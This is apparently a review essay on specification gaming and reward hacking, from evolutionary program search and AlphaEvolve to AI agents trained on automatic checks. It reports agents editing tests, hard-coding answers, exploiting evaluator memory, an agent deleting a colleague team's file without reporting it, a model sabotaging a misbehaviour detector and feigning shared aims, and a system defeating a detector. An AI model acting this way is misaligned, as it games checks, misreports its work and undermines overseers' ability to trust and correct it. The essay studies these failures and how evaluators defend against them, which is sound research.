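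The GenProg report is encouraging but brief, and does not state how many rounds of repair were needed or how anyone checked the final programs. Forbidding behaviour also changes what a program can do, so the successes are not all due to better tests. When Qi and colleagues strengthened GenProg's tests on larger programs, the wrong patches disappeared but no correct ones replaced them. Closing exploits leads to a good result only if the search can also find a genuine solution. In the base-rate calculation, half of the passes are wrong even after designers have closed 99% of the exploits.

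Repairs can also fail because the next search finds another flaw. The physicists who worked with Punch corrected their carbon model once and gave up when the next search broke a different law. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this problem is permanent. They start from five assumptions, including that quality has many dimensions, that an evaluation covers only some of them and that effort is limited. Under these assumptions, an optimised agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. The conclusion follows naturally, but whether the neglect does harm depends on the task. NASA's antenna worked well because the team could measure almost everything the mission needed from it.

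### Searches that are too strong

Another view is that an imperfect score is useful up to a point and that the mistake is to push it too far. With rare, huge errors, for example, the top scorer among 100 candidates had a value of 2.3, but the top scorer among 10,000 on the same test had a value of zero. Skalse and colleagues cite real training runs with a similar pattern, in which true reward first rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the drop by comparing the true reward under full optimisation with its highest earlier level.

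*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But some proxy with only a modest amount of information can still improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

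Designers can limit the search by stopping early, testing fewer candidates or choosing less greedily. Skalse and colleagues' possible alternatives to reward maximisation include quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of candidates instead of always taking the best. In a large population with rare huge errors, a random choice from the top 1% would have an expected value of about 2.4. Exploits make up a tenth of that group, and the rest are genuinely very good. A random choice from the top 0.1% would almost always be an exploit. The right fraction depends on how common exploits are, which designers usually don't know.

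Developers of language models often use a different limit, a penalty for moving the model's outputs away from those of an earlier version, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when rewards have heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a model produces an exploit worth a million points once in every thousand outputs. This adds 1,000 points to its average reward, although 99.9% of its outputs are unchanged. With even larger and rarer exploits, the average reward can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. A reward with a fixed maximum prevents this failure.

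A weaker search does not help if exploits are easier to find than genuine solutions. With the rates in the base-rate example, a search of 10,000 random candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one exploit but only a 1% chance of finding a genuine solution. A shorter search would be even less likely to find a genuine solution. Feldt's suspiciously good brake programs appeared almost at once, and many of GenProg's wrong patches needed only a single deletion. Program repair improved when SPR searched a wider range of changes, because that range included more of the correct ones. Limiting the search works best when good candidates are common and serious exploits are rare.

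### Systems that can reach too much

The remaining view is that a variant should not be able to reach anything it could exploit. The program that deleted the answer files and Eurisko's H59 both succeeded only because they could change the records that determined their scores. Lehman and colleagues give another example from a 1997 student competition in a game like noughts and crosses, played on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Limiting how far away a player could move would have prevented this without changing how the competition scored games.

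Wang and Huang argue on theoretical grounds that the ways an agent's work can go well or badly multiply as it gets more tools, because tools interact, while the effort spent on evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Suppose designers can run ten tests per tool and every combination of tools needs its own test. With ten tools, 100 tests cover at most 10% of the 1,023 combinations. With 20 tools, 200 tests cover about 0.02% of more than a million. This example exaggerates the problem if most combinations never occur or behave predictably, but it shows why adding a tool can make an unchanged test less adequate.

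They also conjecture that agents above some level of capability move from exploiting an evaluation to damaging it. The deleted answer files suggest that such capability is not always necessary. Random edits and selection produced a program that could not plan but still destroyed its own test, because it had access to the files. A more capable agent might find less obvious ways to do this.

The remedy is to keep the test, the answers and the record of scores where variants cannot change them, and to give each variant only the actions it needs. This can block a whole class of exploits at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Lenat's protected code and the switch in the Simplex architecture are examples of such protection. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that anyone who optimises a reward must limit either the set of possible policies or the optimisation to prevent reward hacking.

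But it does not prevent an exploit that uses only permitted actions. Sims's creatures fell over using only their own bodies and gravity, and GenProg must be able to delete code because deletion is sometimes the correct repair. Skalse and colleagues also point out that the line between tampering with a reward and exploiting it is imprecise. A reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering if it received information about the tampering's effects. In that sense, deleting an answer file also exploits a gap in the test.

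Designers can also block only the unintended solutions they know about. When Layzell ruled out mains hum, for example, his circuits picked up radio signals instead.

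## Language models as the source of variation, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have used language models as the source of variation in selection loops, usually with an ordinary program scoring the results. A language model can write new code to suit a purpose, whereas a genetic algorithm mutates strings at random and GenProg could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program.

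### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind published FunSearch, the first well-known system of this kind, in December 2023. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each axis such that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, the largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch produced a program that built one with 512.

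AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, followed in May 2025. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and compares it with FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of outputs from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, benefits from stronger models and usually needs only thousands of outputs.

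A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The evaluation function runs a program, counts the lines in the network it builds and deducts points for forbidden loops. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs and puts them in a prompt for the language model, along with the description and any advice from the user. The model writes a changed version, the evaluation function scores it, and high-scoring versions become starting points for later cycles. The model's weights stay the same, unlike those of AI agents that developers train on test results.

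A call to a language model takes far more computation than adding one line to a network. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly evolved programs that search for a good construction rather than programs that build one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and may try millions of possibilities without another call to the model.

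### What informed variation reaches sooner

Georgiev and colleagues tested the system on the puzzle of how far a stack of identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. With *n* blocks, the answer is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* block lengths, so four blocks can reach just over one length. The researchers hid much of the context and gave the model the scoring code. The model worked out from the code which conditions limited the stack, and the system had the correct formula after one or two cycles. The code allowed a small tolerance for rounding errors, and the final program kept the stack inside the limit by twice that tolerance. Another check let the upper blocks lean too far by up to one tolerance, and the model could have used this loophole too, though it would have gained almost nothing.

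Language models can use information in ways that random mutation cannot. In one problem from finite geometry, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions well short of the best known size. When the researchers ran it again and told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually reached that size.

The same ability makes elaborate exploits easy to find. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One reported a program that created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. In the programming language Python, an object can contain its own code for calculating its length, so if a score depends on the number of items in a list, that code can return a thousand for a list of ten.

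This exploit worked even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, because the function got the length from the candidate's own object. An evaluator can avoid the problem by accepting only plain numbers and counting them itself.

Redefining a length takes perhaps 60 characters of code, and the code scores no points until most of them are correct. Random typing with 100 possible characters would produce one particular version about once in 10^120 attempts. A language model was trained on many such definitions and can write one in a single step.

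Informed variation can make exploits a smaller share of the programs that pass, yet produce them sooner. In the earlier base-rate example, one random candidate in 10,000 was an exploit and one in a million was a genuine solution, so 99% of passes were exploits. If a language model raises the rate of exploits to one in 1,000 and the rate of genuine solutions to one in 100, exploits make up only 9% of passes but appear ten times sooner. A run of 1,000 candidates then has a 63% chance of containing at least one exploit, and the search will select it if it scores higher than the genuine solutions.

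A stronger model is not always a better source of variation. On one simple problem, a model that cost 15 to 30 times less per unit of text needed only about twice as many calls, so it was much cheaper overall. On harder problems it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheap ones, possibly because weaker models added variety.

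### Faults in the evaluators

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried asked for a function *f* that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

(smallest value of ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* for *t* from 0 to 1) / (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)²

AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Mathematicians had already proved that the true score cannot exceed 0.411, but every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored above that limit.

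For a simpler example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function sin²(10π*x*) is zero at each of these points, so the estimated area is zero, although the true area is 0.5. The ratio above divides by the square of an area, so a function can get almost any score if it is nearly zero at the points used to estimate that area but not at the points used to estimate the rest of the ratio.

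Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The evaluator can then add up the areas of rectangles instead of sampling. It can also find the minimum over *t* exactly, because the upper integral changes linearly between multiples of the interval width, so its minimum must occur at one of them. They did not rerun this problem, but the same restriction worked well on several related ones. In one, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two other researchers independently reached 0.9016, and a longer AlphaEvolve run then raised the bound to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps.

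Their evaluators had similar gaps when a condition had to hold everywhere but the code checked it only at certain points. For example, a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between the points checked. Some evaluators also queried a cheap language model, and programs exploited its unreliable answers.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve automated attacks on a language model's safeguards. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, much as GenProg's test program had counted a crash of PHP as a pass. The team changed the metric to count a missing response as a failure, and they report that this mitigated the problem.

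### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known public error of this kind came from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary loop to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed its kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard software library.

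Engineers outside the company soon tested the published kernels and found that one Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with that of a correct reference program. When the reference ran first, it left its answer in memory, and the kernel could apparently receive the same memory for its own output. It then passed without doing the whole calculation. When an engineer ran the kernel before the reference, it failed.

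Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper.

A rough calculation can expose some false speed-ups without any knowledge of the exploit. A kernel has to read its input at least once. If the input is 1 gigabyte and the chip can move 3,000 gigabytes per second, reading it takes at least a third of a millisecond, so a kernel timed at a hundredth of a millisecond cannot have done the work. The proven limit of 0.411 exposed the false scores in the integration problem in the same way. Such limits catch only results that are impossibly good, so a false speed-up of 20% would look plausible.

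### How one exploit spreads

In most of these systems, a high-scoring program becomes an example for the language model. If the score came from an exploit, the model can pass it on by leaving the exploit's code in place while changing something else, without rediscovering the exploit or recognising it as one. The new program then inherits the false score.

Suppose each prompt contains two programs chosen at random from the population, and the model copies a trick that appears in either of them. If a share *x* of the programs contain the trick, the share in the next generation is

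1 − (1 − *x*)²

If the trick starts in 1% of programs, it is in 2% after one generation, 47% after six and 99% after nine, even if it earns no extra points. Ordinary crossover does not have this effect, because a child takes each part of its string from only one parent. If the model copied the trick only half the time, the trick's share would grow only if it raised the score, which exploits usually do.

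FunSearch divided its programs among separate populations, called islands, to keep them varied. At intervals it emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest, and restarted each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This delays the spread of an exploit but does not stop it. With ten islands, an exploit that outscores everything else on one island will on average occupy two after the first restart, four after the second, eight after the third and all ten after the fourth.

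An exploit can also spread without anyone copying its code. When AlphaEvolve scores programs on how much they improve the best construction found so far, a faulty construction with an impossible score becomes the starting point for every later program, and no genuine program can beat that score. A correct answer of 0.38 to the integration problem would count as no progress if the record already stood at 5.

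Deleting the first faulty program is not enough, because its descendants and its record remain. Users in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues often started with short trial runs, checked the results and launched a corrected version before committing to a run of several days. Restarting from a clean program loses some genuine progress. The alternative is to correct the evaluator and rescore every stored program and construction, which keeps the genuine ones.

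### Exact checks and formal proof

Mathematics has an advantage over most other uses of these systems because mathematicians can often check the final object separately from the program that found it. For example, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592. Mathematicians can check the arrangement without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it.

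Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot always determine whether two spheres overlap. During the search, the evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres and accepted arrangements whose total was very close to zero. The researchers then proved mathematically that an arrangement with such tiny overlaps could be adjusted into an exact one. They did not complete this step for some other problems. They accepted certain arrangements of points on a sphere if the error was below 10⁻⁸, and they describe these as candidates that still need a proof.

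Rounding can erase an entire term from a calculation. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly. High-degree polynomials often contain large terms that nearly cancel, so the same loss can hide a point where the function changes sign. For a problem that depended on the last sign change, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator using ordinary arithmetic with one using exact fractions. The fast one could accept wrong answers, while the exact one was slower, which matters when a search has to score thousands of programs. A common compromise is to search with a fast evaluator and check only the best results more carefully. They did this for another family of polynomials, which they tested on a finer grid of points after the search.

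The strictest check the researchers used was a formal proof, in which a computer verifies every logical step. AlphaEvolve had found a general construction in finite geometry that seemed to work for infinitely many prime numbers. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for the construction's size and a proof. For three dimensions, a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The proof for four dimensions involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

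Even an exact check can lead to too broad a conclusion. In a problem about sums and products of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve found sets that seemed slightly better than the best known growth rate. The evaluator measured these sets correctly, but the problem concerns growth in the limit. The researchers concluded that the advantage existed only because the numbers were fairly small, around a billion, and would disappear as they grew.

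Checking an unexpected result can also show that the designers were wrong. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve to confirm which constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true. They thought they knew the complete answer, but AlphaEvolve could not rule out some constants they believed were impossible. They found their mistake when they looked at the polynomials it had used. They had relied on a case in which all the roots are real and equally far from zero, but the problem also requires the roots to add up to zero, which is impossible for five numbers that are each 1 or −1. Another mathematician later proved the two new inequalities suggested by the results.

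### A second agent and human review

Few tasks outside mathematics allow a proof, so users also rely on people or other programs to look for loopholes. Google DeepMind added a critique agent to AlphaEvolve's interface. Before a run starts, this language model checks the experiment's setup for weaknesses that the development team has seen lead to exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was effective at finding common weaknesses, but that exploits still often emerged during the runs. One user said that apparently good results often came from cheating.

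The study does not report how many loopholes the agent caught or compare experiments with and without it. Several of its authors helped build the system they were evaluating. The study provides good evidence that exploits remained common despite the agent, but little evidence of how many the agent prevented.

The agent works from known patterns and reads the setup before any candidates exist, so it is likely to miss an exploit that depends on unusual code written later. An agent that inspected the candidates themselves could notice a redefined list. But if its verdict affected the score, it would become part of the evaluator, and selection could then favor programs that got past it. Georgiev and colleagues had already seen this happen with cheap language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that test well, also produced a version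 that defeated a detector built to catch its errors. Similarly, a rule in Eurisko had once corrupted the record of which rules deserved credit.

Human reviewers cannot read everything either, because a run can generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly looked at the constructions, pictures of them and the curve of the best score. Gains within rounding error suggested that a run was no longer making real progress. These methods suit mathematicians because an expert can often see at once that a network or a packing is wrong. They would be less useful for a fast kernel whose output is a long list of numbers.

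Partial credit can help a search, but it can also reward solutions that are almost valid. One user wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. A score that accepted only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance, so the user asked about partial credit, but noted that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge. Users also tracked the best solution with no violations separately, so that they would not mistake an almost valid solution with a high score for a success.

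### Gains on the search score and on test data

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed comparison between what a search selected for and how its result performed on other data. They wanted better probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave AlphaEvolve an existing design, the attention probe, and it generated and scored about 2,500 variants. Each score combined several error rates on validation data. They then tested the starting design, an early variant and the final one on separate test data.

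| Error on test data | In the search score? | Starting design | Early variant | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long texts | Yes | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks missed in short texts | Yes | 10.0% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Attacks missed when disguised by known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Attacks missed when rewritten as stories | No | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
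| Overall weighted error | In part | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |

The overall error fell by 28%, mainly because the new designs could find attacks in very long texts. Kramár and colleagues estimate elsewhere that the search closed about half of the gap between the starting design and a perfect probe. The two figures may differ because that estimate comes from the original run, before they reweighted the errors and retrained the probes on more data.

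They also report that the test results improved less than they had expected from the search scores. They attribute part of the gap to noise. A probe's performance depends on the random numbers used to start its training, and some of the early progress probably came from selecting lucky starts. They reduced the problem by training each variant several times and combining the results. Averaging four training runs halves the noise but makes each evaluation take four times as much computation.

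The search score did not include jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak row shows that the early variant missed 42% of these attacks, compared with 2% for the starting design. The final design recovered much of the loss but still missed more than four times as many as the starting design. The probes became better at catching attacks rewritten as stories, which the score also left out, but the search did nothing to preserve performance on either category.

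The improvement on long texts was also not measured entirely independently, because the search score used some long-text data that the researchers otherwise kept for evaluation. They think this did not seriously distort the results, partly because the designs also did well with a different language model on unrelated tasks, such as sorting news stories by subject. On those tasks, however, the final design and the starting design had practically the same median score, 0.983 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the search did no general harm, but it does not confirm the gain on long texts, because the tasks did not test the ability to handle them.

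The researchers had also designed new probes by hand, and the best of these performed about as well as AlphaEvolve's. They recommend short runs before long ones, with extra measurements that the search does not optimise. When those measurements lag behind the score, the researchers look for the reason and fix the evaluator before running the search again.

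## AI agents trained and judged by tests, 2025 to 2026

The language model in AlphaEvolve does not change during a run, so users can remove an exploit by deleting the programs and records that contain it. AI agents are language models that run commands, edit files and use other tools over many steps, and developers train these models on test results. If a shortcut earns a reward in training, it changes the model's weights. Deleting programs and records does not undo that change, and the model may take similar shortcuts in other tasks.

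### Training on automatic checks

Developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits it with many of AI's gains in reasoning. The developers collect tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or faulty code with a test suite. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the program gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In one common version, training then adjusts the weights for each attempt in proportion to

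reward − average reward of all attempts at that task

Suppose one of eight attempts at a task passes. The average reward is 0.125, so training makes every step of the successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and every step of the others slightly less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. When a task has no honest solution, perhaps because its tests are faulty like many in SWE-bench Verified, the model learns nothing from it until an attempt passes by using a shortcut, and training then makes that shortcut more likely.

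As a simplified calculation, suppose 1% of a model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes, and each round of training makes the model reproduce its passing attempts in the proportions in which they occurred. Each round then multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 1 divided by the pass rate of honest attempts, so shortcuts take over faster when honest attempts pass less often.

| Honest attempts that pass | Shortcuts after one round | Shortcuts after four rounds |
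|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 14% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 86% |
| 5% | 17% | 99.9% |

Shortcuts therefore spread fastest on tasks the model can rarely solve without them. Developers still need these tasks for training, because the model learns little from the ones it already passes.

A bad patch from GenProg affects one program, but a model uses the same weights for every task, so training that makes it more likely to edit a test file in one project can make it more likely to do so in others. How far the behaviour spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how reward hacking emerges, and describes it in *Investigating reward hacking*. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning, and suspect this was because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise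 the behaviour from one coding problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised it much more readily.

### ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this habit in *ImpossibleBench* with coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so they counted every pass as cheating. They had a language model alter the tests for existing problems to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong, so a test might require 3 where the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found any that were flawed.

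They built 349 tasks of each version from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming puzzles. To check the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the altered tests on the original fix and on an empty patch, and removed any task where either passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 also used less direct methods. Some of their programs recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or counted how often a function had run so that it could return a different answer the second time. Others returned an object that counted as equal to anything, much like the AlphaEvolve program that redefined the length of a list.

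Small changes to the set-up had large effects on GPT-5:

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to "pass all tests", so some of the cheating under them could have come from obeying a contradictory order. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers left that phrase out. The option to stop cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1's.

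Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those problems. It stopped the agents from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but did not stop less direct methods.

Allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models. Agents cheated most on tasks whose original versions were easy. An agent may still need to understand the code to cheat, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that this takes longer on hard tasks. The higher cheating rate on easy tasks is compatible with the calculation above, in which hard tasks favour shortcuts, because the calculation concerns which behaviour training rewards,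 whereas ImpossibleBench measures what a trained model does when no honest attempt can pass.

They also found that stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The UK's AI Security Institute found no such link with capability in 2026. It gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and ran each model 475 times. Every model tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute thinks the rate depends more on how developers trained the model than on its capability. This fits with how training on automatic checks works, since two equally capable models may have trained on tasks with very different loopholes. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that more capable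 models use more sophisticated hacks, which could be true even if they don't hack more often.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether learning to cheat on coding tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

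When the researchers also asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. After further training on human ratings, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so a test consisting only of conversations would have missed the fault.

Anthropic then tried changing the instructions the model received during training. The trained model misbehaved far more in other ways when the instructions strictly warned against reward hacking, and much less when they said that hacking was allowed. Anthropic calls instructions that allow hacking "inoculation prompts" and says it uses them when training its Claude models, as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect.

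A possible explanation is that training reinforces what a model does in response to particular instructions. If the model earns a reward by taking a forbidden shortcut, training reinforces breaking rules to get a reward, whereas taking a permitted shortcut breaks no rule. The Decoder reports a similar theory, that permission stops the model from generalising from cheating to deception and sabotage.

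This is consistent with the finding that strict instructions reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues instructed finished models, whose weights did not change when they disobeyed, whereas Anthropic's experiment rewarded the model for disobeying. A developer could reasonably permit a shortcut during training and forbid it in use, but permitting it leaves the loophole open, and the model still learns to use it. Because of the hints, the experiment is also better evidence of what follows from learning to cheat than of how often models learn to cheat unprompted.

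Anthropic published further research in August 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research again found more serious misbehaviour in models after they had learned to cheat in training.

### Rates from CheatBench and Gray Swan

Two public benchmarks from late 2026 compare how often current agents take shortcuts. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released one of them, CheatBench, in September. Its tasks fall into ten categories, including mathematics, research, programming and office work. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), each task contains bait, such as a file with a finished answer. The instructions do not expressly forbid using the bait, so the benchmark measures whether the agent recognises that using it would defeat the purpose of the task.

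Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal counts three kinds of behaviour as hacking: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

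The table shows the published overall rates for the main developers. A dash means that the reports do not give one.

| Developer | CheatBench, September | CheatBench, October | Gray Swan, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Astra 48.2% | – | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% |
| Anthropic | – | Claude Opus 5.5 11% | Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% |
| Meta | – | Muse Spark 1.3 39% | – |
| Google | – | Gemini 75% | Gemini 4 models 8.0–19.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
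| xAI | Grok 4.6 81.5% | Grok 78% | Grok 4.7 50.9% |

Infobae reports the September figures, in which Astra had the lowest rate of any model, 48.2%. IT Brew reports the October figures, including 75% for DeepSeek. The two sets are not directly comparable. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists Muse Spark 1.3 among the models in the September results, so its rate must have been at least 48.2%. In October its rate was 39%, under the same name and version number. The Center for AI Safety had probably changed the tasks, the surrounding software or the way it calculated the rate.

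For Gray Swan, Faisal also gives 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5 and 16.6% to 44.1% for four models whose weights anyone can download. Gray Swan (2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates, from 0.7% to 9.5%. The company says it pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Why the rankings differ

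Grok ranks near the bottom in both benchmarks, but the top rankings differ. IT Brew reports that Opus 5.5 was the most honest model in CheatBench and Muse Spark the second most honest, so any other model in the October ranking must have had a rate of at least 39%. In Gray Swan's test, Astra did better than Opus 5.5.

Different definitions of cheating probably account for much of this difference. A model that has learned to respect boundaries but treats any available file as fair to use would do well in many of Gray Swan's scenarios and badly on CheatBench. The model versions also differ. Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after CheatBench's October results, and developers can change a model's behavior considerably in that time.

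Another difference is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on their results. In September the Center for AI Safety ran several models in their developers' own harnesses, such as Codex for Astra and Claude Code for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. *CheatBench* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, states that results depend on the harness, the wording of the task, the agent's permissions and the behaviour of the grader.

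The mix of tasks in a benchmark can also reverse a ranking. Infobae reports that Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks but 100% of knowledge tasks such as writing reports. Its overall cheating rate would be 52.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 14.5% on one with nine game tasks for every knowledge task. A model that cheated 40% of the time on both types would therefore appear to cheat less than Fable 5.1 on the first benchmark and more on the second.

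Opus 5.5's 4.1% in Gray Swan's test has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so it does not clearly differ from the results of models a few points away. Grok's 50.9% is far outside that range. Running the same model versions in the same harness on both benchmarks would show how much of the benchmarks' disagreement comes from their definitions and tasks.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. METR records how long software tasks take a skilled person, then estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

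On METR's tasks, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

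Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats successfully on five and fails one. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count the cheating attempts as failures, 80% if they leave them out and 90% if they count them as successes. The horizon is probably below 16 hours in the first case and above 16 hours in the other two, where evaluators have to extend the curve beyond their data if the set contains few longer tasks. Leaving out Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

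Counting the attempts where Sol cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed them all without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Leaving them out assumes that Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat, which overstates its ability if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. METR's standard method is to count them as failures. This gives the most cautious of the three estimates, but it still depends on detecting the cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

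Scores on other tests are inflated in the same way. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports that 22 models passed 41.5% of their attempts at 23 cybersecurity tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for answers to test questions. Blocking their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the tests, lowered their performance by about 15%.

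### Comparison with blind evolution

Selection alone can explain some of these behaviours. A reward based on test results gives the same credit for an honest pass and an undetected shortcut, as GenProg's score did. Adding a detector to the score changes which shortcuts are rewarded, as Ofria's screen did in Avida.

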